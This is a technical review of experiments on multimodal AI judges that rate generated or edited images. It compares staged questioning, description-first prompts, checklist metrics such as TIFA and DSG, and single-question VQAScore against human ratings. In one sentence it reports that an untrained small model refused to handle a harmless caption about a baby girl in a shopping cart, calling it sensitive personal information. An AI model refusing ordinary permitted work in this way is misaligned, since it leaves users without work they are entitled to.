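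Ku and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-4V, again without testing the caption separately. When GPT-4V rated the visual quality of edited images, its scores had a correlation of 0.226 with human scores if it also received the inputs, such as the instruction and the original image, and 0.427 if it saw only the result. For pictures that combine several concepts, the correlations were 0.073 and 0.303. The researchers removed the inputs mainly to avoid giving the model several images at once, so the extra images, rather than the text, may have lowered the correlations.

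Both results suggest that agreement depends a good deal on what the model can see at each step. This supports sending the questions as separate requests, but it doesn't favour any particular order. It also weakens one argument for keeping everything in one conversation, which is that more context always helps.

### A percentage that does not match the table

Tu and colleagues state that answering before scoring raised the Spearman correlation by 17% and Kendall's tau by 40%. The figures in their own table give much smaller gains:

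Spearman: 0.5048 / 0.4842 = 1.043, a gain of about 4%

Kendall's tau: 0.3816 / 0.3564 = 1.071, a gain of about 7%

None of the other rows gives 17% and 40% either. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025) repeated both the table and the percentages when they published the paper under the same title at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. A reader who relied on the text would think that answering before scoring is one of the most valuable stages, but removing it made the smallest difference of any part they removed.

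Even the 4% is uncertain. With 150 pictures, a correlation of 0.505 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.62. All the versions rated the same pictures, so the differences between them are more reliable than this interval suggests, but a difference of 0.021 is still too small to rely on. The losses from dropping the extracted list or the whole decomposition are more convincing.

### The same judge model with a one-pass prompt

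Tu and colleagues also compared the full staged procedure with VIEScore, a good alternative, on all 301 pictures, using GPT-4o as the judge model for both. This is a harder test than the ablation, which compares the procedure only with weakened versions of itself. The staged procedure had a Spearman correlation of 0.557 and a Kendall's tau of 0.429, compared with 0.555 and 0.417 for VIEScore. VIEScore had the higher Spearman correlation with two of the three human raters, and the staged procedure had the higher correlation with the third. Both methods did better than the other question-based metrics in the table, such as DSG at 0.470 and VQAScore at 0.512.

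VIEScore is a stronger baseline than a bare request for a number because it asks for a rationale and fixed sub-scores. Ku and colleagues also have the model rate visual quality in a separate request that shows only the picture. VIEScore thus gave GPT-4o a few well-chosen criteria without making it write and answer eight questions per picture. The result shows that three long steps gained almost nothing over a much simpler method, but it does not rule out a gain over a bare prompt.

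In the ablation, the version with no decomposition reached 0.368 on 150 of the pictures, while VIEScore reached 0.555 on all of them. The samples differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The ablation's undescribed prompt was probably much worse than VIEScore. Whether stages appear to add 0.14 or nothing therefore depends largely on which single prompt they are compared with.

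*T2I-Eval-R1* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, breaks the comparison down by aspect. The figures are Spearman correlations, and the last column gives agreement among the human raters.

| Aspect | Staged GPT-4o | VIEScore with GPT-4o | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.443 | 0.486 | 0.843 |
| Attributes | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.857 |
| Relations | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.945 |
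| Overall | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.869 |

If stages help most where a task splits into parts, they should help more with attributes and relations than with appearance. Only attributes fit this prediction, and only by 0.015. Relations showed the opposite, even though a rater making a quick judgement might skip a question like "Is the cat standing on the hood of the car?" This is possibly because the scoring step uses a written answer instead of the picture, which would hurt most when a position is hard to describe, but nobody has tested this explanation. On every aspect, both methods agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other.

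### Training a small model on staged ratings

Tu and colleagues built the procedure both to get better ratings from GPT-4o and to produce training data for a cheaper model, MiniCPM-V-2.6, which has about 7 billion parameters. Without training, this model could not carry out the first step. It left out questions, repeated itself endlessly, or refused, as with the caption "A baby girl standing in a shopping cart holding an umbrella", which it said involved sensitive personal information. The difficult part for the small model was deciding what to ask, since its ratings were about as close to people's as GPT-4o's were when GPT-4o supplied the extracted list and questions.

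The researchers had GPT-4o rate about 14,000 pictures in stages and trained MiniCPM-V-2.6 on the results. They also trained a second copy of the model on GPT-4o's VIEScore-style ratings of the same pictures. This comparison is fairer than most because both copies started from the same model and were trained on ratings from GPT-4o.

| Judge model | Spearman |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, untrained, with the VIEScore prompt | 0.294 |
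| MiniCPM-V-2.6, trained on VIEScore-style ratings | 0.510 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, trained on staged ratings | 0.580 |

Training the small model on VIEScore-style ratings raised its agreement with human judgement by 0.216, and training it on staged ratings instead raised agreement by a further 0.070. This put the small model above its teacher, GPT-4o, which reached 0.557 with the same staged procedure.

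GPT-4o gave about 43% of the training pictures a score of 9 out of 10, so Tu and colleagues evened out the distribution by repeating examples with rare scores. When they left out this rebalancing, the staged model reached only 0.477, below the VIEScore-style model. They do not report whether they also rebalanced the VIEScore-style data. If they didn't, the rebalancing could account for the whole 0.070 advantage of the staged ratings.

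In the training experiments, the correlation fell most when the model answered all the questions about a picture at once. It was 0.392, compared with 0.580 when the model answered each question separately. Tu and colleagues call this an improvement of over 50%, but the increase from 0.392 to 0.580 is 48%. Their claim fits the figure of 0.594 that their appendix lists for what appears to be the same trained model. Either way, the effect is large and favours a checklist over a staged conversation. The model did best when it could not see the other questions or its answers to them, and the researchers explain this by saying that the questions otherwise interfere with each other.

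Ma and colleagues later showed that a small judge model does not need the stages when it rates. They used reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for giving a score close to the right one. It rates each picture in a single request and reached a Spearman correlation of 0.587 on the same 301 pictures, against 0.580 for the model that Tu and colleagues trained on staged ratings. Its Kendall's tau was slightly lower, at 0.438 against 0.441.

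The two judges started from different models, so this is not a clean comparison. Ma and colleagues also took their training scores from the earlier training set, where GPT-4o had produced them in stages. The stages may therefore have helped to create good training scores, even though the new judge could apply what it had learned without them. Training details also mattered more than the choice between the two approaches. When the researchers stopped giving partial credit for near misses, the correlation fell by about 0.11.

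### Observing before judging

*MJ1*, by Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), is the most recent of the three projects and uses the newest judge model. The judge compares two responses to the same request and has to pick the one that people preferred. It works through five stages:

1. Describe each image.
2. List the claims that each response makes.
3. Check those claims against the descriptions.
4. Evaluate both responses on criteria for the task.
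5. Give each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The model writes all five stages in one reply rather than over a conversation, but the evaluator fixes their order, and the model can see the earlier stages as it writes the later ones.

Kumar and colleagues give a more specific reason for starting with a description than the older work does. According to research they cite, a multimodal model attends less to the image as its reply gets longer. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may therefore rely mostly on its own text by the end. Describing the images first puts the visual evidence into words while the model is still attending to them. Moving the description later could test whether this order matters, but the paper reports no such test.

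The researchers tested the stages without training, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on 500 pairs from each of two tasks in the MMRB2 benchmark. They compared the five-stage prompt with one that asked the model to reason freely and choose. The last row below shows the trained model's result on the full 1,000 pairs for each task.

| Version | Image editing | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, free reasoning | 62.4% | 53.4% |
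| Untrained, five stages | 66.2% | 55.1% |
| Trained, five stages | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The stages raised accuracy by 3.8 points for image editing and 1.7 for reasoning. With 500 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain for editing is suggestive and the gain for reasoning could easily be due to chance. The five-stage prompt also lists criteria for each task, such as whether an edit preserves the rest of the original image. If the free-reasoning prompt lacked those criteria, they could explain the gains just as well as the stages.

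Kumar and colleagues' main results, which cover the full set of pairs, list the same untrained model at 59.5% for editing and 57.3% for reasoning. Compared with those figures, the five stages look better for editing than the experiment suggests, with a gain of 6.7 points, and worse for reasoning, with a loss of 2.2 points. This is a further reason for caution, because the choice of sample and baseline prompt can evidently shift the results by about as much as the stages do.

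This test did not cover text-to-image generation, although MMRB2 includes it and it is the task closest to rating a picture against its caption. The result may not carry over to that task, because a response that consists only of a picture makes no written claims and so leaves little to evaluate in the second and third stages.

In a separate experiment, they gave the untrained model the right images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance with the wrong or blank images, so the five-stage judge does use the images. But they did not test the free-reasoning prompt under the same conditions, and its accuracy might have fallen just as much. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the stages make the model examine the images more carefully.

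Training had a much larger effect than the stages. Kumar and colleagues first trained the model on examples of staged reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for making the right choice, using the right format, and choosing the same response when the order of the two was swapped. The last reward addressed position bias, since the model had been picking the first response about twice as often as the second. Average accuracy over the four tasks in MMRB2 rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro at 76.3%. Accuracy on text-to-image generation rose from 60.0% to 80.2%.

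For image editing, the stages account for about 4 points of the 16-point gap between free reasoning and the trained judge, and for multimodal reasoning, about 2 points of a 23-point gap. The choice of model also matters more than the stages. GPT-4o, the judge in the experiments by Tu and colleagues, averages 59.7% in the same table, almost 17 points below Gemini 3 Pro.

The stages might still contribute indirectly, by giving the model a structure that makes training more effective. Kumar and colleagues argue that they do, because a judge that has to check claims against its own descriptions receives more reward when those descriptions are accurate. To test this, they would have had to train the same model on the same 70,000 examples with free reasoning, which they did not do. The single-request judge that Ma and colleagues trained gives some reason to think such a model would perform nearly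 as well.

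## Experiments in which added reasoning steps changed nothing or lowered agreement

More reasoning doesn't always bring a model's ratings closer to people's. In early 2024, GPT-4V's agreement with people fell by almost half when researchers had it reason in more steps before giving a score. In 2026, three newer models rated the creativity of pictures no better, and in one case worse, with their reasoning switched on. Neither experiment used a staged conversation about how well a generated picture matches its caption, so they don't directly contradict the positive results.

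### More steps for a judge that already analysed

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well multimodal models judge written answers to questions about images. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs, including photos, charts and maths problems, and had several models write answers. The judge model then scored one answer from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, or ranked several. Six of the researchers made the same judgements to provide the human standard.

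The ordinary prompt already told GPT-4V and Gemini to analyse an answer before judging it. In the longer version, the model first worked through the image and instruction together, then the image, then the instruction, before doing that analysis. Because both versions included reasoning, the experiment tests only the effect of adding more steps. The appendix prints the ordinary prompts but not those for the added steps, so readers cannot check whether the wording of the added steps contributed to the result.

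The figures below are averages over ten datasets. Agreement on scores is the Pearson correlation with people's scores, and agreement on choices is the share that match people's choices.

| Judgement | GPT-4V, ordinary | GPT-4V, added steps | Gemini, ordinary | Gemini, added steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | 0.557 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.144 |
| Choice between two, with ties | 0.683 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.291 |
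| Choice between two, without ties | 0.806 | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.377 |
| Ranking (distance from people's order, so lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.419 | 0.400 | 0.509 |

GPT-4V's scores and its choices without ties got worse on all ten datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scores' correlation fell by 46%, and accuracy on choices without ties fell by 10%.

The comparison has a flaw. The researchers ran the added steps on "a selected subset" of the items, but nearly all the figures for the ordinary prompt match their results for the full set. If the subset was harder than average, some of the loss comes from the items rather than the steps.

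Gemini's results are less reliable still. With the ordinary prompt, it would not process AI-generated images, so it has no result for that dataset. With the added steps, it does have results for those images, so the researchers may have used a later version of the model, and the change of version could explain part of the fall. The average correlation of 0.299 for the ordinary prompt also seems to be a mistake, because the sum of nine correlations was divided by ten. Dividing by nine gives 0.332, which makes the fall larger. Gemini's accuracy of 0.377 is lower than guessing between two answers would give, probably because it called many ties where people saw a winner, or often failed to give a usable answer.

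On the dataset with AI-generated images, GPT-4V's correlation fell from 0.458 to 0.192 and its accuracy without ties fell from 0.922 to 0.845. This dataset seems the most relevant to image rating, although the judge rated written answers, for example about how a picture relates to a list of keywords, and not the pictures themselves.

That difference matters because GPT-4V hardly needed the pictures to choose between answers. On a smaller sample, it made the same choice as people in 86.8% of pairs without ties when it had neither the image nor a description of it. A detailed description raised this only to 87.8%. Scores depended more on the image, with a correlation of 0.299 without a description and 0.435 with one. Steps that examine the image can't add much to a choice that the text mostly settles. By contrast, judging whether a picture shows a black cat on a white car requires seeing the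 picture or reading a description of it.

### Fewer hallucinations but worse verdicts

Chen and colleagues think that errors accumulate across the added steps and distort the verdict. In these steps, the judge writes down its understanding of the image and its own response to the instruction before it evaluates other responses. If either contains a hallucination (a detail that is not in the image), the mistake can carry over into the judgement.

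However, the researchers report that the added steps reduced hallucinations by 28% to 49% on a set of difficult cases, depending on the kind of judgement and the step. The sample was probably small, since all nine percentages they report are multiples of 1/39 (48.72%, for instance, is 19/39). Still, if hallucinations did become rarer, the remaining ones would have to have done much more damage to explain the loss of agreement.

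Writing its own response first might lower the judge's agreement with humans even when that response is correct, because the judge may treat it as the standard and mark down good answers that differ from it. The researchers could have tested this by removing that step and keeping the image description. If this is what happened, the result is less relevant to image rating, because a judge that describes a picture has not made one of its own to compare it with. An early score might still act as a standard in a similar way.

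### How often the same verdict came back

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of consistency. They repeated the judgements six times with GPT-4V and Gemini and counted how often more than half of the runs gave the same result.

| Judgement | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | 61.1% | 5.4% |
| Choice between two | 67.5% | 54.7% |
| Ranking | 41.8% | 33.8% |

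GPT-4V was more consistent even though it ran at a higher temperature. Some of the differences between rows come from the number of possible results. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, while a choice between two has three outcomes including a tie, so runs are more likely to match by chance when the judge chooses between two answers. But Gemini's 5.4% is very low for a five-point scale, so a single score from that model meant little, whatever its average agreement with people.

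The researchers do not report repeating this test with the added steps, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning makes verdicts more or less consistent.

### Creativity ratings with reasoning on and off

*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) provides a cleaner and much more recent comparison. It tested three models that can either answer at once or reason at length first, giving each model the same prompt in both modes. The models rated the creativity of two sets of images from 1 to 5. One set had 992 pictures that DALL-E 3 generated from words people had chosen, each rated by three trained people. The other had 1,500 sketches in which people had turned an incomplete shape into a drawing, rated by a large pool of trained raters. The figures are Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

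| Judge model | Images | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | AI-generated | 0.636 | 0.648 | +0.012 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | AI-generated | 0.572 | 0.570 | −0.002 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | AI-generated | 0.637 | 0.562 | −0.075 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Sketches | 0.550 | 0.544 | −0.005 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | Sketches | 0.462 | 0.444 | −0.018 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Sketches | 0.535 | 0.470 | −0.065 |

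The one increase is small enough to be due to chance. The two drops for Qwen 3.6 Plus are probably real, because each is about two and a half standard errors even if the two modes are treated as independent samples. Reasoning had no measurable effect on the other two models.

The reasoning did change individual ratings. A model's ratings with and without reasoning correlated at 0.68 to 0.76 for AI-generated pictures and only 0.51 to 0.67 for sketches. The ratings also fit the reasoning closely. When Orwig and Beaty removed all digits from the reasoning and had another model guess the rating from the text alone, it guessed the exact rating 69.8% of the time. But the reasoning moved ratings away from human ratings about as much as it moved them closer.

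One reason may be that judging creativity doesn't depend much on seeing the picture accurately. Among sketches that people could identify, the models named the object correctly in 65.1% of cases. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 when they were right about the object and 0.43 when they were wrong. For sketches that people could not agree on, the correlation was 0.55. A stage that improves the description therefore adds little here, but it can help when rating how well a caption matches a picture, because mistaking a dog for a cat would ruin that rating.

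People's ratings of the sketches also had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of pixels that lie on an edge, a rough measure of how much someone drew. Of the six judge models that Orwig and Beaty tested without reasoning, only Gemini 3 Flash correlated more strongly with people's ratings, at 0.68.

The experiment tests free step-by-step reasoning, not staged questions. But the models tended to describe the picture, then assess its originality and quality, then settle on a rating, and an evaluator might have written similar stages. Models like these already do part of what a staged prompt would require.

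Stages could still change how much of its reasoning an evaluator devoted to each topic, though not always for the better. The more of its reasoning a model devoted to the visual quality of a generated picture, the higher it tended to rate the picture's creativity relative to people's ratings. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be careful about adding a question on composition or polish to a rating of something else.

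### Describing the quality of a picture before scoring it

In *A Comprehensive Study of Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Quality Assessment*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that chain-of-thought prompts gave GPT-4V a clear benefit when it rated pictures directly. The plain prompt allowed only a score, while the chain-of-thought prompt first asked for a short description of the picture's quality. Both prompts named the same criteria, such as texture, colour, noise, contrast and sharpness, so added criteria cannot explain the difference, although they could in several of the experiments that favoured stages.

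The researchers tested GPT-4V and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used 150 images from each of seven datasets and three formats, in which the model scored one image, compared two, or ranked several. One dataset, AGIQA-3K, contains AI-generated images, and the figures for it are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Judge model | One image, plain | One image, description first | Two images, plain | Two images, description first |
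|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.420 | 0.677 | 0.599 | 0.771 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.614 | 0.580 | 0.234 | 0.174 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.279 | 0.409 | 0.020 | 0.130 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL | 0.512 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.546 |

GPT-4V's gain of 0.257 for single images is about three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than most experiments on staged questions provide. GPT-4V agreed with people less than LLaVA-v1.6 did with the plain prompt but more with the description, so an evaluator who compared the two models using only the plain prompt would have picked the wrong one.

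The pattern for pairs also held for images that were not AI-generated. When the models compared two images, describing them first raised GPT-4V's correlation on all seven datasets and lowered LLaVA-v1.6's on all seven. On a set of smartphone photos, LLaVA-v1.6's correlation fell from 0.430 to 0.065. Wu and colleagues observed that the open models could produce irrelevant text, or fail completely, when prompts became more detailed. In one example with two pictures, LLaVA-v1.6 and mPLUG-Owl2 ignored the second. A model that ignores one of the pictures cannot write a useful comparison, and asking for one gives it more chances to make errors.

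GPT-4V did not gain in every setting either. When it ranked several distorted copies of an image with the original in view, describing them first lowered its correlation from 0.824 to 0.761 on one dataset and from 0.844 to 0.806 on another. When it ranked images without an original, the descriptions raised its correlation on all three datasets. On a dataset about small colour differences, its correlation never rose above 0.124 with any prompt or format, since a description doesn't help if the model can't detect the difference.

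The paper credits the gains to breaking a complicated judgement into simpler parts and to using knowledge of the scene to infer quality. It did not test filler text of the same length, so the gains might come more from the extra writing than from its content. This is still one of the better experiments in favour of a description stage, but it supports only one such stage, in the same reply as the score, and does not test a longer sequence.

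### Where reasoning models judge better

Results from *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. In the study, 25 judge models chose between two written answers about an image, on one criterion at a time. The tasks included open-ended ones, such as describing a photo, and ones with a checkable solution, such as maths problems and visual puzzles. Every judge had to justify its choice before making it.

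OpenAI trained o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5, but not GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. The table shows the share of choices that matched people's, averaged over five criteria for each kind of task.

| Judge model | Open-ended tasks | Tasks with a checkable solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| o3 | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 80.9% |

The reasoning models beat GPT-4o by 8 to 11 points on the tasks with a checkable solution and did no better on the open-ended ones. They also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The pattern still makes sense, because judging a maths solution means checking a series of steps, which takes time. Rating a picture is usually closer to the open-ended tasks, except when the caption lists many conditions that the judge can check one by one.

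Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it a better judge, even of reasoning. Xiong and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by rewarding correct answers to problems. The training made the models better at solving problems but not at judging solutions. It also made them worse at recognizing trade-offs. When people preferred one answer for its logic and the other for its concision, the retrained models were more likely to prefer the same answer on both counts. This resembles a halo effect, and Xiong and colleagues link it to training that rewards only the overall result.

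### The larger effect of comparing two images

Changing the form of the question seems to have a larger effect than adding stages. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of determining which of two images a judge model prefers. The model either scores each image separately, with the higher score winning, or sees both images and has to choose one. The figures are the share of verdicts that matched people's, for generated images from GenAI-Bench and edited images from EditScore-Bench.

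| Judge model | Generated, separate scores | Generated, direct choice | Edited, separate scores | Edited, direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7% | 61.9% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward-Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 73.3% |

Direct choice raised Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement by 11.4 points on generated images and 25.4 on edited ones. The gain on edited images is more than six times the gain from the five stages in *MJ1* on image editing without training. UnifiedReward, which had already been fine-tuned to judge images, gained little on generated images and lost slightly on edited ones. Direct choice probably helps most when a model has not learned a stable scale.

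Direct choices were also more consistent than separate scores. Over five runs with Qwen3-VL 8B, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for direct choices and 0.73 for separate scores on GenAI-Bench, and 0.71 and 0.58 on EditScore-Bench. Li and colleagues attribute the lower consistency of separate scores to the difficulty of applying an absolute scale the same way each time.

Part of the benefit of comparing two images directly comes from making the model choose a winner. On pairs where people saw a winner, Qwen3-VL 8B called a tie nearly 40% of the time when it was allowed to, and its accuracy was 54.9%, against 83.9% when it had to choose. Scoring the images separately reached 73.4% on what appears to be the same set of edited images, so an evaluator who switches to direct comparison but keeps a tie option may lose the whole gain.

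The older experiments show that the judge must also be able to handle two images at once. In 2024, on AI-generated pictures with the plain prompt, GPT-4V's correlation was higher when it compared two images than when it scored one (0.599 against 0.420), but LLaVA-v1.6's was much lower (0.234 against 0.614). The similarly sized open models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 don't seem to have this problem.

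Direct comparison ranks images without rating them, so it doesn't show whether the best one is any good. It also needs many more requests than a staged rating. Comparing every pair in a set of 100 images takes 4,950 requests, or 9,900 if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders to guard against position bias, as Li and colleagues do. A staged rating with five prompts per image would take 500. An evaluator can also combine the two methods by having the model describe both images before it chooses, which gave GPT-4V its best result on AI-generated pictures in 2024.

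### What could reconcile the results

The clearest contrast comes from two 2024 experiments with GPT-4V. The model agreed with people more when it described a picture's quality before scoring it, but less when it took several extra steps before an analysis it was already writing. The tasks were different, but the results fit the idea that the first look at the evidence helps far more than later ones. Two of the experiments in which added steps raised agreement also partly fit this idea. In X-IQE, more than half of the gain came from criteria and a format that made the model analyse first. In the procedure by Tu and colleagues, answering questions after a description added almost nothing.

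X-IQE's earlier stages still brought some improvement over a prompt that already included analysis. This may be because they gave the judge only a general description of the picture it was about to rate, whereas the extra steps in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* also had it produce its own response, which could compete with the one it was judging.

How much a description helps probably also depends on the task. It helps when the rating depends on details that an AI rater can miss in a quick verdict, such as a cat's colour or the noise in a photo. It should help less with creativity, where even a wrong description did little harm.

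Model strength alone does not explain which models gained from stages. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1.6 were both weak, but MiniGPT-4 gained from stages while LLaVA-v1.6 mostly lost agreement when it described the image first. GPT-4V gained, and the much stronger models of 2026 gained nothing. A stage may help only if the model can carry it out and would not otherwise have taken in the same information. LLaVA-v1.6 often failed to carry out the stages. Kimi K2.5 may have taken in the information without them, since it rated creativity just as well without writing anything down. MiniGPT-4 fits this explanation only if its strict output format is what allowed it to carry out the stages.

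Such an account is easy to fit after the fact, and none of these experiments tests it. A proper test would have one current model rate one set of generated pictures in three ways, with no stages, with a description only, and with several stages. People would rate the same pictures for caption match and creativity. If the account is right, the description should improve the caption-match ratings for pictures with details that the model tends to miss, the further stages should add little, and the creativity ratings should hardly change.

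## Question-based metrics compared with single-question metrics

Evaluators who only want to know whether a picture matches its caption often don't use a conversation. Some use a form of checklist, splitting the caption into small questions and counting how many the judge model answers correctly. Others ask one question about the whole caption. Researchers have compared these two designs much more often than they have tested staged questioning. Since 2024, single-question scores have usually agreed better with human judgements of caption match. This may be because of how the method turns an answer into a score rather than because it leaves the caption whole.

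### Counting correct answers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, introduced one of the best-known question-based metrics. It works in three steps.

1. The language model GPT-3 reads the caption and lists its elements, such as objects, colours and positions. For each element it writes a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question, along with the right answers.
2. A second language model answers the questions from the caption alone. The program drops any question on which the two models disagree.
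3. The judge model answers each remaining question from the picture, without seeing its other answers. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

For the word "black" in the cat caption, the questions might be "Is the cat black?" and "What colour is the cat?"

Hu and colleagues tested TIFA by having people rate how well 800 pictures from five generators matched their captions. TIFA's Spearman correlation with those ratings ranged from 0.49 with the worst judge model, ViLT, to 0.60 with the best, mPLUG. The CLIP score's correlation was 0.33. The five judge models ranked in the same order for agreement with people as for accuracy on the questions, so a question-based metric should improve as judge models do.

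The separate answers also show what a generator gets wrong, which a single score for the whole caption cannot do. The Stable Diffusion models of the time did well on colours and materials but poorly on shapes, counting and positions.

### When one question depends on another

TIFA's questions have some obvious faults. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" tests for both the motorcycle and its color at once, and two questions about the same object give that object twice the weight. The judge model's answers can also be contradictory, such as that there is no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue.

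*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents DSG, a metric designed to fix these faults. A language model breaks the caption into the smallest facts that someone could check in the picture, writes one yes/no question for each, and records which questions depend on which. On 30 captions, experts judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions covered only one fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were free of duplication, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

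Under the dependency rule, a question counts only if the answer to every question it depends on was yes. The table applies the rule to the caption "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car" in three invented cases. In the second, the judge model treats the dog in the picture as the cat when it answers the later questions. In the third, the picture matches the caption exactly, but the judge model misses the cat at first.

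| Question | Grey cat beside a white car | Black dog on the hood of a white car | Correct picture, cat overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a car? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cat black? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the car white? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cat standing on the hood? | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score without the rule** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Score with the rule** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

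The rule does not change the score of the grey cat picture, because both objects are present. It rightly lowers the score of the dog picture, but it lowers the score of the correct picture just as much. The answers are identical in those two cases, so the program cannot distinguish a picture with no cat from one in which the cat was overlooked.

Under the rule, a mistake about an object therefore lowers the score more. Suppose a picture is exactly right and the judge model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Without the rule, the average score is 0.90. With the rule, each colour question counts only if two answers are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and the position question only if three are (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73), so the average falls to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.73) / 5, or 0.83. A lower average would do no harm if it affected all pictures equally,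 but the random variation also grows. The standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 0.25 because one wrong answer about the cat now loses the points for three questions.

Whether the rule helps depends on whether missing objects are more common than overlooked ones. Tu and colleagues tested this by comparing their staged procedure with other metrics on 301 generated pictures.

| Metric | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
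|---|---|---|
| DSG with the rule | 0.458 | 0.351 |
| DSG without the rule | 0.470 | 0.366 |
| VQAScore (one question about the whole caption) | 0.512 | 0.371 |

DSG did slightly better without the rule, by 0.012. This was true for each of the three human raters, but the difference is too small to prove that the rule does harm. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the rule brings scores closer to people's. The rule might do better on the TIFA pictures, because Hu and colleagues told their raters that a missing object's attributes and relations also count as missing.

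Tu and colleagues' comparison is useful because it isolates one feature, but it shows only that one way of combining separate answers was no better than a simpler one. It does not test staged questioning. In DSG, the judge model never sees its earlier answers and gives no overall verdict. The program uses the answer about the cat to decide whether the answer about its colour counts. In a staged conversation, a model that had written "there is no cat" could take that into account when asked about the cat's colour, or look again and correct itself.

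### One question about the whole caption

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduces VQAScore, the third metric in that table. The evaluator puts the full caption into a fixed question. For the cat picture, the question would be "Does this figure show 'a black cat standing on the hood of a white car'? Please answer yes or no."

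The evaluator does not wait for the answer. A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

Here i is the picture, t is the caption and q(t) is the question made from the caption. A picture of a grey cat beside the car might get a probability of 0.10, and one of a black cat beside the car 0.25. The model would answer "no" for both, but the better picture still has the higher probability.

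Lin and colleagues argue against splitting captions mainly because the small questions can lose the meaning of the whole. For example, DSG split the caption "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily" into questions such as "is the someone talking angrily?" A judge model cannot answer this properly because the question doesn't identify which person is meant. The cat caption doesn't have this problem because it contains only one cat and one car. The argument should therefore matter most for captions with several similar objects or people.

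They also argue that a plain yes or no doesn't record how confident the model was, and that some models answer yes far too often. VQAScore is also simpler, since it doesn't need a second model to write the questions.

Single-question metrics are simpler, but a score of 0.10 does not show whether the cat's colour or its position was wrong. The evaluator also needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

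### The same judge model used both ways

VQAScore's lead over DSG in the table from Tu and colleagues could come from its model, CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained themselves. The lead is also much smaller by Kendall's tau (0.371 against 0.366) than by Spearman. A fairer comparison uses the same judge model for both methods.

Lin and colleagues first compared the two kinds of metric on Winoground, a set of matching puzzles. Each puzzle has two photos and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A metric's score is the percentage of puzzles in which it matches all the photos and captions correctly. People score 85.5%, and random guessing scores 16.7%.

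| Judge model | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.5 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 46.0 |

VQAScore easily beat the question-based metrics with every judge model, but the test puts those metrics at a disadvantage. They did worse than guessing, probably because two captions made of the same words often get the same share of correct answers, and a tie counts as a failure. VQAScore uses probabilities, which almost never tie. The test's puzzles are also designed to confuse models about word order, which is a different problem from rating generated pictures with ordinary captions.

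The results on human ratings are more relevant, and there the gap is mostly smaller. Both metrics in the next table used LLaVA-1.5.

| Test set | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| EditBench | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| COCO-T2I | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| TIFA160 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.0 | 76.0 |

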